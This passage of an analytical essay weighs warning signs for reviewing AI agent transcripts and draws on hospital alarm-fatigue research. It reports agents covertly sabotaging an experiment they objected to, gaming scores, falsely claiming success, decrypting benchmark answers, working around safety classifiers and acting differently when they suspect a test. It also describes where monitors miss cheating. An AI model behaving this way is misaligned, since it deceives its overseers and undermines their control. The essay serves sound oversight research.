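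Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, made this comparison with Kimi K2.5, an open model. They asked it to improve a company's funding email, and it found a document showing that the company's main client used the product for mass surveillance. In 65% of runs the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. In the others it refused the task or improved the email as asked. The model mentioned a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved almost identically whether or not it did. The remark was therefore incidental, with a likelihood ratio close to 1 for each behaviour. Aditya and Gerson think the model noticed that the setting was artificial but didn't work out what they were measuring, so it would have had no reason to change what it did.

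Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) studied a more serious behaviour in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They placed each agent in a fictional AI company that was about to run an experiment the agent had objected to, and counted how often each model secretly sabotaged the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Covert sabotage | No covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|
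| Mentioned a possible test | 7 | 5 |
| Did not mention one | 4 | 4 |

The remark appears in 64% of the runs with covert sabotage and 56% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.15, almost the same as sign A's 1.125. The sample is tiny, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.4, so the remark could be moderately good evidence of covert sabotage or even evidence against it. In eight of the nine runs without covert sabotage, Gemini interfered with the experiment but told the team, so those runs weren't harmless either.

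Mentions of tests look like a much better sign if we pool all 12 models that Lynch and colleagues tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly all the covert sabotage and also mentioned tests most often, in 60% of its runs. The ten models from other companies mentioned them in at most 10% of theirs. Across all 240 runs, the likelihood ratio for a mention is between 4 and 15, depending on the exact counts for those ten models. But most of that comes from a mention indicating that the transcript is Gemini's, which the developer already knows. Someone testing a sign should therefore compare misaligned runs with benign runs of the same model on the same task.

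The choice of scenario can also make an uninformative sign look informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model showed more than trivial awareness of being tested in about 6% of the transcripts from an automated audit, generally in the most extreme scenarios. If extreme scenarios also provoke more misbehaviour, pooling them with ordinary ones would make remarks about being tested seem to predict misbehaviour, even if they did not predict it within any single scenario.

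Some models also talk about tests a lot. LatchBio, a biology software company, read some of the 2,544 transcripts it had collected from Kimi K3 and found that the model constantly referred to a "grader", even when there wasn't one (*Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*). A reviewer who flagged every mention of a grader would be flagging this model's ordinary way of working.

### Adding and removing the awareness

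Comparing runs without intervening in them can't show whether awareness changes behaviour, because a third factor might cause both. Researchers have therefore tried changing the awareness directly.

Telling a model that it is being tested can help show whether awareness of the test affects its behavior. When peralice did this, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often, but its predecessor's cheating rate barely changed. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, began each prompt with a note saying it was part of an evaluation. The bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the note, most models had shown little or no sign of evaluation awareness in their reasoning, although Kimi and Qwen models had mentioned it often. The paper concludes that hidden awareness probably wasn't causing the original bias, because the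 note shouldn't have affected a model that already knew about the test.

These experiments show that some models behave differently when told about a test. *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace* found that models' written reasoning did not reliably predict how their behaviour would change when eight models were told, over 16,000 runs, that they were being evaluated. In one Qwen model, mentioning the evaluation in the reasoning at first seemed to account for an effect of 22 percentage points on behaviour, but the effect vanished in a second sample, for which the analysis had been fixed in advance.

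Researchers can also remove the words and see whether the behaviour remains. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects) to Python code more often in test-like settings than in ordinary use. They then regenerated parts of the reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The gap between test-like and ordinary settings was still 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Mentions of a test therefore can't have been the only cause, and a reviewer who relied on them would have seen nothing unusual in these runs. Type hints are harmless, though, and the researchers trained the habit deliberately, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

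Researchers can also suppress a model's internal awareness of being tested, as in an experiment in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Anthropic had found that some internal features, such as one for "fake or suspicious content", grew stronger during training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, suppressing these features made the model mention tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, argues that this is what one would expect if awareness had been reducing misbehaviour.

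If so, a remark about a test would be a sign of good behaviour in those scenarios, with a likelihood ratio below 1. But a feature for suspicious content might also help a model notice a scam in real use, so suppressing it could make the model less careful for reasons unrelated to tests.

The effect doesn't seem to be general. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed evaluation awareness in two models, and neither became more biased towards self-preservation. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the study's highest awareness rate, 42.6%, but a self-preservation rate of only 12.7%. The researchers could not suppress its awareness, so they could not tell whether the low rate was genuine or a response to the test.

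### Awareness can improve behaviour or worsen it

Some of this disagreement may come from what the model thinks the test is for. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes two studies with very different results. In 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated made a model take fewer covert actions. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial, and that it took more unethical actions when it saw the scenario as a puzzle or a test of its abilities.

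In some runs, recognising a test is a step towards misconduct. BrowseComp is a benchmark that measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. The model could hardly have looked for those answers without first recognising the benchmark.

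When awareness of being tested improves behaviour in some scenarios and worsens it in others, the effects can cancel out, so that remarks about a test look unrelated to behaviour on average. A narrower sign might do better, such as a remark about a test followed by a decision that depends on that awareness. Anthropic already measures something like this from its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to mean that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

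However, cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can calculate the sign's likelihood ratio. If misalignment is rare in these audits, a sign that appears in 43% of transcripts can have a ratio of at most about 2.3, even if every misaligned run shows it. It would therefore be a weak reason to pick out a transcript.

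A model's remark about a test is therefore a poor reason to investigate a run, but it can be a good reason to trust the test less. Researchers already use such remarks this way. Aditya and Gerson excluded runs in which the model mentioned a test from their main analysis, and Lynch and colleagues chose their main case studies from runs without such remarks. If a model cheats much less when it knows about a test, as Fable 5.2 did, its good behaviour in a test it has recognised is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

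### A score above real progress

An agent whose score is higher than its work deserves may have cheated, or it may have done the work badly and failed to notice. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task to tell these cases apart, with honest failures as the hard negatives.

The agent had to match four orders with their delivery records, and it could see a score equal to the share of orders it had marked complete. It could cheat to raise this score by dropping required orders from the list or marking orders complete without evidence. In an honest failure, it might cite the right records but write down the wrong quantities. In three example runs on a longer version of the task, the score was 100% although only half of the orders were correct. The agent cheated in two of these runs and failed honestly in the third.

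To label each run, Kezendirane replayed it and undid the suspect action. If the score fell, the action had inflated it. The honest failure had no suspect action to undo, so its score stayed at 100%. This definition of cheating didn't depend on the gap between score and progress, so Kezendirane could test the gap as a sign.

The first study used 60 runs by an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In 29 of the 35 honest failures, the score was higher than the agent's real progress, a false positive rate of 83%. Even if every attempt to cheat had produced such a gap, the gap's likelihood ratio against honest failures would be at most 1.2. Including the nine honest successes, which could not have a gap, raises the limit only to about 1.5.

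A later study used a different agent and an easier version of the task, and only one of its 162 honest failures had a score above real progress. The agent usually did some of the work correctly and then didn't mark it complete. A score above real progress would have been a much rarer and more suspicious sign in that study, but there were only four attempts to cheat, too few to measure the sign's sensitivity. A sign's false positive rate may change when the agent and the task change.

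### Better monitors on the same runs

Kezendirane then tested whether AI monitors could separate cheating from honest failure in the 60 runs, 14 of which contained an attempt to cheat. One prompt listed two specific kinds of cheating to look for. Another defined cheating as any action that raised the score without real progress.

| Monitor | Attempts to cheat caught | Honest failures flagged | Likelihood ratio |
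|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two kinds | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, by effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | can't be calculated |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two kinds | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 22.5 |
| Program with two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 35 |

The first monitor, a small one, missed only one attempt to cheat, but it also flagged most of the honest failures, so its flags are weak evidence of cheating. With the better of its two prompts, Gemini missed five attempts, but a flag from it raises the odds of cheating about 14 times as much as a flag from the first monitor.

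These figures are rough because they rest on only 14 attempts to cheat. Using the same formula as before, the 95% interval for Gemini's ratio of 22.5 is about 3 to 160, and one more false alarm would have halved the ratio. The interval for the small monitor's 1.6 is about 1.2 to 2.2. Gemini's flags were therefore probably better evidence than the small monitor's, but the 22.5 is too uncertain to plan a reviewing budget around. Changing the prompt or the evidence that Gemini saw gave ratios from 9 to 25.

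In the later study, with the same prompt about two kinds of cheating, the small monitor flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes. Kezendirane concludes that it flagged a lot of ordinary work, slightly more often when the work went wrong. Adding easy negatives to the test wouldn't have made this monitor look good, but testing on honest failures alone would have wrongly suggested that failure was the main cause of its false alarms.

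Extra evidence didn't help the small monitor either. In one version of the test, it saw the full log of actions. In another, it also saw a computed list of what each action had changed, which nearly revealed the answer. With the list, it caught 13 attempts instead of 10, but its false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20, and its likelihood ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.6.

Kezendirane also tried a kind of cheating that no prompt mentioned. Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but flagged none of the 30 runs. The small monitor flagged all 30 when it saw the log without the computed list, and none of the 25 similar honest runs in the larger of two tests. But every one of its explanations that Kezendirane checked described things that hadn't happened. Its flags might still be useful as an alarm, but a reviewer who relied on its explanations would look for the wrong thing.

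### Confident claims of success

Agents often announce that they have finished when they haven't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer about a refund when the database has no record of one. If the agent admits it couldn't do the task or hands it to a person, the run is an honest failure.

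Advani collected 9,876 customer service runs from eight model families on the tau2-bench benchmark, which checks the final state of a database to decide whether each run succeeded. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with a false claim of success, 753 were honest failures and 361 were unclear. Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each one's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot", and human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of 200 cases.

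Five AI judges then read a sample of the runs and decided whether the agent had completed its task. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an AUROC of only 0.64 for separating false successes from real ones. It did no better when it was given the benchmark's specification of the correct result. All five judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The judges relied on confident language. Among failed runs, they consistently rated those with confident closing messages as more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning that the judges gave the honest failure the higher suspicion score in at least 70% of pairs.

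A confident announcement of success can be good evidence that the task was done. In this collection, 17.5% of all runs failed, but if every successful agent announced its success, only 7% of the runs with a confident announcement would be failures. The announcement can't help a reviewer find false successes, however, because they have confident announcements by definition. Among the runs that announce success, which a reviewer most wants to sort, real and false successes sound alike, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

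peralice nearly made this mistake when reading Fable 5.2's transcripts. A grading program had marked some runs as cheating, but from the model's own description of its solutions, the program seemed to be wrong. On a closer look, the model had said that its code used slightly different numbers from the ones actually in it, which hid a real difference in what the code did.

An agent's reasoning can also be misleading. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had the highest rate of false success in tau2-bench, at 79% of its failures. Its reasoning tended to consist of arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

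### Actions instead of announcements

Advani repeated the study with AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. These agents write no closing message, so the judges saw only the sequence of actions. The judges did even worse, with a best AUROC of 0.54, because they treated long, complicated sequences as evidence of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC fell from 0.37 to 0.27 after Advani gave it the task and a reminder that agents can't change anything just by reading.

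A simple statistical program trained on labelled runs did much better on the same kind of data, reaching an AUROC of 0.95 on tasks it hadn't seen. The pattern it used was fairly easy to understand. Agents in false successes tended to look things up repeatedly, change nothing, and then report that they had finished, while agents in honest failures were more likely to retry an action meant to change something.

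A similar program for tau2-bench, which used the words in the transcript, had an AUROC of 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. At the same flag rate, the best judge found 13% of the false successes, but 58% of its flags were correct, so it looks more precise than the program.

That comparison is misleading because nearly half of the runs in the judge's test set were false successes, while the program's figures imply that only about 7% of its runs were. The program was about 13 times as likely to flag a false success as to flag any other run, and the judge about 1.5 times as likely. If about 7% of runs were false successes, only about 10% of the judge's flags would be correct.

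The program for tau2-bench also relied on wording that differs between kinds of work. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Using 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new setting brought it back to about 0.8. Signs based on wording may therefore need retesting in each new setting.

### Checking what actually changed

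In these studies, what the agent did to the system was a better sign than how it described its work. Kezendirane's two-rule program checked whether the agent had dropped a required order or marked one complete without evidence. The AppWorld program picked out runs in which nothing had changed, and neither program relied on inferring the agent's intentions.

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) took this approach further. They had people label 456 of more than 31,000 public runs, and 69% of the labelled runs contained reward hacking. Their system detects reward hacking using records kept by the computers that run the benchmark, which show, for example, what the agent could read and what reached the grader. It was 96% accurate, compared with 36% for a detector that only read transcripts.

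Accuracy alone doesn't determine a likelihood ratio, but it can set a lower bound on one. If the 96% accuracy applies to the same mix of runs, the system misclassified 4% of them. Even if every mistake was a false alarm, the false positive rate among the 31% of runs that were honest would be 13%, and the likelihood ratio would be nearly 8. On the same mix, the transcript-only detector's 36% accuracy would be worse than labeling every run as reward hacking, which would be right 69% of the time.

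*BenchShield* also shows why reviewers should check what happened in each run instead of suspecting every run on a task that allows cheating. In one task, the correct answers had leaked onto the internet. One agent worked from the data it was given, while another copied the leaked answers, and both got full marks. Reviewers could tell the runs apart by the record of what each agent had downloaded, but not by the opportunity to cheat, which was the same in both.

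Checking the final result isn't enough in cases like this, because research cited by Advani found broken rules or procedures in 27% to 78% of the runs that a benchmark had counted as successes. State records aren't always enough either, since someone has to decide whether a downloaded file was a legitimate source or a leaked answer. Fixed rules find only the kinds of cheating their writers anticipated, and Kezendirane's two rules caught none of the unfamiliar kind.

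Letting someone else check the work may reduce misleading reports. In the airline and retail domains of tau2-bench, only the agent can change the database, and 45% to 48% of failures were false successes. In the telecom domain, the simulated customer can check the result independently, and the figure was 3%. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one domain allowed such checks, and it had just 15 false successes.

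### Signs of deliberate scheming

None of these results show which signs would reveal an agent deliberately pursuing a hidden goal. Kezendirane's labels describe what the agent did, so they can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion. Advani's labels have the same limitation, since an agent can falsely claim success by mistake.

Natural cases are very rare, if there are any. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's internal monitoring found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered, always to finish the user's task. The monitoring found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception. Whether there was none or the monitors missed it, Anthropic has no examples of either from real work on which to measure a sign's sensitivity.

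Staged cases can fill part of the gap, but researchers have to search for scenarios that produce them. Lynch and colleagues developed their scenarios by trying variations on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The signs in those transcripts might reflect sabotage, or Gemini's response to one particular story.

Remarks about tests don't help much to separate misaligned runs from benign ones. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) altered the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model, to push it towards scheming or towards sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. Both changes raised its evaluation awareness by a similar amount, so a model that mentions a test might be scheming or trying to please the researchers.

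An agent's stated reasons are also a weak guide to its motives. When Aditya and Gerson removed the ethical concerns from the surveillance documents, Kimi K2.5's rate of whistleblowing fell from 65% to 35%, about three times the drop from any other single change. Yet ethics was not the reason the model gave most often. Kimi also added its concerns to the email in 88% of runs when the recipient was the company's board, but in only 23% when it was a regulator and 11% when it was landlords. In another experiment, Aditya and Gerson traced a case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour, which they had written for it. A reviewer who read only that transcript could easily have mistaken the deception for scheming.

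The studies so far suggest one sign worth testing, a report that leaves out a change the agent made without permission. Gemini's sabotage included such an omission, which a program could look for by comparing the report with the system's records. But agents also leave out important things for ordinary reasons. Smyth and colleagues found that agents missed files and misled users about it in more than half of their runs. If unauthorised changes go unreported nearly as often in benign runs as in misaligned ones, this sign will be no better than sign A. A team can measure the rate in benign runs without first finding an agent that schemes.

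## Whether false alarms make people miss real ones

A sign that mostly flags benign runs wastes reviewers' time. Critics of monitoring for many weak signs often go further and claim that after hundreds of false alarms, a reviewer will miss a real case. If so, adding weak signs to a monitor could reduce the number of misaligned runs that people find. Hospitals have the longest record of research on this problem. Doctors and nurses call it alarm fatigue, meaning that people respond more slowly or weakly to alarms after many that needed no action.

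A death in 2010 made the problem widely known. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient at a prestigious American hospital whose heart stopped after several low heart rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. But nurses may forget most of the alarms they hear, including the ones they handle well, so the lack of recall is weak evidence that these alarms were missed. A red flag taken from one bad transcript is weak evidence for the same reason, since it may be just as common in good transcripts.

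### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the 77 beds in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists checked all 12,671 alarms that the monitors gave for six heart rhythm problems the hospital considered important enough for an audible alarm, and found that 88.8% were false. The paper calls this the false positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false, so the positive predictive value was about 11%. Because the nurses checked only alarms, their figures don't show how many rhythm problems the monitors missed.

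One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. The monitor missed some of this patient's heartbeats because the heart's electrical signal was weak in most of the leads (the views of the heart that the electrodes provide). Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

### True alarms that need no action

An alarm can be accurate and still not matter. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 502 were true. One patient accounted for 334 of these, and an implanted device quickly ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

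So 13% of these alarms were true, but only 0.3% were true and lasted long enough to need treatment. A perfectly accurate monitor would still have sounded 502 times for those 12 events. The hospital had also set an audible alarm for another rhythm, for which guidelines recommend no treatment, and it sounded 4,361 times.

The same distinction applies to agents. A monitor may be right every time it reports that an agent reworded a refused command, but the flag still isn't useful if reviewers never act on it.

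### Do nurses respond more slowly?

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms about patients' conditions were accurate, but only 12.9% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 38.9% were accurate and 1.0% were actionable.

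The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window, and counted how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward |
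|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward, but the slowdown in the ward's raw figures was uneven. After 80 or more nonactionable alarms, nurses answered half of the new alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes in the group with the fewest such alarms. However, they took 57.6 minutes to answer three quarters of them, compared with 17.8 minutes in that group.

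This study was observational, so it doesn't establish that the many useless alarms caused the slow responses that followed them. Patients with many alarms may have needed more care, which would have kept their nurses busy, and the sample was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness. A nurse who has answered 80 harmless alarms from one child may also have learned, say, that a sensor keeps slipping, so waiting longer before answering the next alarm might be sensible.

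The study also couldn't show whether nurses were slow to reach patients who needed help, because it classed alarms as potentially critical by type, and very few of those alarms required anyone to intervene.

A larger study by Bonafide's team suggests that nurses can often tell which alarms are critical and still answer those quickly despite frequent false alarms. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that 50 of the study's 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were critical. Nurses responded to those 50 in about a minute on average, while the median response time for all alarms was 10.4 minutes.

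Nurses probably used other information to decide which alarms were urgent. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, they responded faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and when an earlier alarm had needed intervention. They were also faster early in a shift and in their first year of work. The last two results could reflect fatigue, although experienced nurses may be better at judging which alarms can wait.

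### Matching responses to reliability

In experiments, researchers decide how many alarms are false, so they can separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of difficult patients. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% took an all-or-none approach.

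Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Write v for the share of alarms that are true. A person who answers a random share v of the alarms answers only that share of the true ones, and the share of correct decisions is

$$v^2 + (1-v)^2$$

When v is 25%, this person misses 75% of the real events and makes the right decision 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and answering every alarm would miss no real events. Sign B raises 540 flags, of which 7.4% are correct. A reviewer who likewise opened only 7.4% of them would read about 40 transcripts and find about three of the 40 misaligned runs.

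Reviewers can usually check a flag before deciding what to do about it, and this matters a lot. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 people worked in a simulated chemical plant. In the first experiment, nobody could check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten alarms, 16 answered some and three answered nearly all.

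In the second experiment, people could check an alarm, which took about eight seconds and stopped them from doing their other work. The habit of ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, people checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. However, the groups where at least half the alarms were false completed about a fifth less of their other work than the corresponding groups in the first experiment.

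Making each check take about 14 seconds had little effect. But when the researchers added another task, people whose alarms were 90% false again ignored most of them. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) had found that the difficulty of the main task had only a modest effect, so workload may matter most when people have to choose between checking alarms and doing something else.

These results favour flagging broadly if there are enough reviewers to check the flags. They are less encouraging for a team that adds 1,000 flags a week to the work of already busy reviewers. The experimental tasks were also much easier than reviewing transcripts, because each block had only 100 decisions and a check always revealed the truth.

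False alarms can also make a warning useless without making people worse at the task. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), early warnings helped people spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner, even when only 80% of the warnings were reliable. In a second experiment that included false alarms, the warnings didn't help. The two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so the false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

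### People miss rare things without any alarms

Reviewers may miss misaligned runs simply because such runs are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The effect occurs even without alarms, so removing false alarms may not eliminate it.

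Experts also miss more cases when cases are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which experts missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers when they viewed a set in which cancer was common.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people who search for rare targets demand more evidence before saying that a target is present. Their ability to recognise targets usually doesn't decline, so they move to a stricter threshold on the same ROC curve.

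Suppose a searcher misses 7% of targets and wrongly reports a target in 7% of images without one. If the strength of the evidence follows the bell curves that psychologists usually assume, a threshold strict enough to miss 30% of targets would cut false reports to about 0.8% of those images. The likelihood ratio of a report would rise from about 13 to about 90. The stricter threshold is worth using when targets are rare and both errors cost the same, but not when a miss costs $1 million and a false report costs $50.

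Some of the misses have other explanations. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty responses they can correct if they get the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses to lapses of attention. A second look would help with hasty responses and shorter sessions might help with lapses of attention, but neither would necessarily change how much evidence a reviewer demands.

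Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the low-prevalence effect was stronger, or appeared only, when people learned after each answer whether they were right. Without that feedback, people who classify things one at a time sometimes broaden their idea of what counts as a target instead. Transcript reviewers often don't find out what they missed, so they might become too strict about what counts as misalignment, or they might start to include ordinary shortcuts.

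### Would a wider net find fewer cases?

A broad warning sign lowers the proportion of misaligned runs among those people review, which may make reviewers worse at recognising them. But it also flags more of the misaligned runs. In the running example, sign A flags 90 of the 100 misaligned runs and sign B flags 40. Even with time to read every flagged run, reviewers would find fewer misaligned runs with sign A if their recognition rate for the flagged misaligned runs was less than 44% (40/90) of their rate with sign B.

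The measured drops in detection vary widely. In an extreme case, players of a game searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

| Study | Found when common | Found when rare | Misaligned runs found with sign B | Misaligned runs found with sign A |
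|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 93% | 70% | 37 | 63 |
| Evans and colleagues | 88% | 70% | 35 | 63 |
| Illegal items game | 92% | 27% | 37 | 24 |

The last two columns apply the "common" rate to the runs flagged by sign B, of which 7.4% are misaligned, and the "rare" rate to those flagged by sign A, of which 0.11% are. If the rate drops as much as Wolfe or Evans found, reviewers still find many more cases with sign A than with sign B. If it drops as much as it did in the game, they find fewer.

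It is unclear whether mammography or the game is closer to transcript review. Sign A's 0.11% is in the range where players did worst, but that range applies to individual kinds of item, and players were also looking for more common kinds. The game may therefore be a better guide to finding an unusual kind of misalignment among familiar kinds. A wide net could reduce detection, but only if the drop were much larger than the one in mammography.

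Such a drop also wouldn't refute the cost argument for reading everything. With $50 reviews and $1 million losses, reading a random transcript is worthwhile if reviewers recognise more than 5% of misaligned runs. A team with time for only a few hundred reviews should start with sign B whether or not its reviewers get tired.

### The Epic sepsis alerts

Some misses happen because the alert never went off, not because of fatigue. Epic, which makes hospital records software, has a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the first version in two county emergency departments and concluded that its alerts did not achieve meaningful sensitivity, so nurses who answered every alert from such a model would still have missed patients. Alerts sent at random would have had a similar specificity.

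The number of alerts can also become a problem when conditions change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused the sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported getting too many. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate. But many of those patients were very ill, and even accurate alerts can be disruptive when there aren't enough staff to respond.

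The second version ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. It also found a low positive predictive value and a heavy alert burden.

The measured burden of false alarms depends on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5% when it counted each hospital stay once. When it counted each of the model's repeated predictions during a stay, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

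Nurses experience alerts one at a time, so the total number of alerts is a better guide to their fatigue. The same could be true of people overseeing a monitor that scores each step of an agent's run. If the monitor flags a misaligned run once and a long benign run 15 times, counting each run once records one false alarm instead of 15, which makes the monitor look much less tiring than it is.

### Which alarms can a hospital remove?

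Hospitals can reduce alarms without replacing their monitors, for example by waiting briefly before sounding one. The San Francisco records give some idea of how much this would help. A 16-bed cardiac unit had 6,196 alarms for changes in the ST segment, a part of the heart trace that can show a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. A change has to last at least a minute to meet the criterion for this problem, and only 542 of the alarms were for changes that lasted that long. A one-minute delay would therefore have cut these alarms by 91%.

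A delay is riskier for ventricular tachycardia. Excluding the patient with the implanted device, waiting 30 seconds would have silenced 156 of the 168 true alarms, but nurses would have learned of all 12 life-threatening events 30 seconds later.

Patient-specific limits can help even more. The hospital's upper heart rate limit was 130 beats per minute, lower than the manufacturer's default of 150. One patient with atrial fibrillation, a persistent irregular rhythm, had an average rate of 130 to 135. In six days this patient set off 15,433 high heart rate alarms and 15,296 atrial fibrillation alarms. If they all sounded, as the default settings imply, they made up 8% of the month's audible alarms. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the atrial fibrillation alarm into a silent message.

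Hospitals can also silence alarms that nobody should act on. None of the 4,361 audible alarms for a heart rhythm that needs no treatment was associated with an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest. But these were only about 1% of all audible alarms, so silencing one useless type of alarm may make little difference to a nurse's workday.

Better evidence can reduce false alarms without loosening the alarm limits. The patient who set off 5,725 rhythm alarms had a weak signal in six leads but an adequate one in the seventh, which the monitor could have used to count heartbeats. Similarly, reviewers can check an agent's suspicious message against a record of what the agent actually changed, when one is available.

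Training staff seems to help somewhat. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterward. An effective response meant checking the alarm and then either dealing with its cause or telling a doctor. Other changes on the units could also explain the increase.

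### Did patients do better?

None of these figures shows that fewer alarms saved lives. A hospital can make its wards quieter by removing useful alarms, so it also needs to count the emergencies that staff reach late. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally believe more alarms cause more fatigue, but they lack evidence on how strong the effect is and don't agree on how to measure it. The two 2026 studies of Epic's model evaluated its predictions and alerts, so they can't establish whether the model helped more patients recover.

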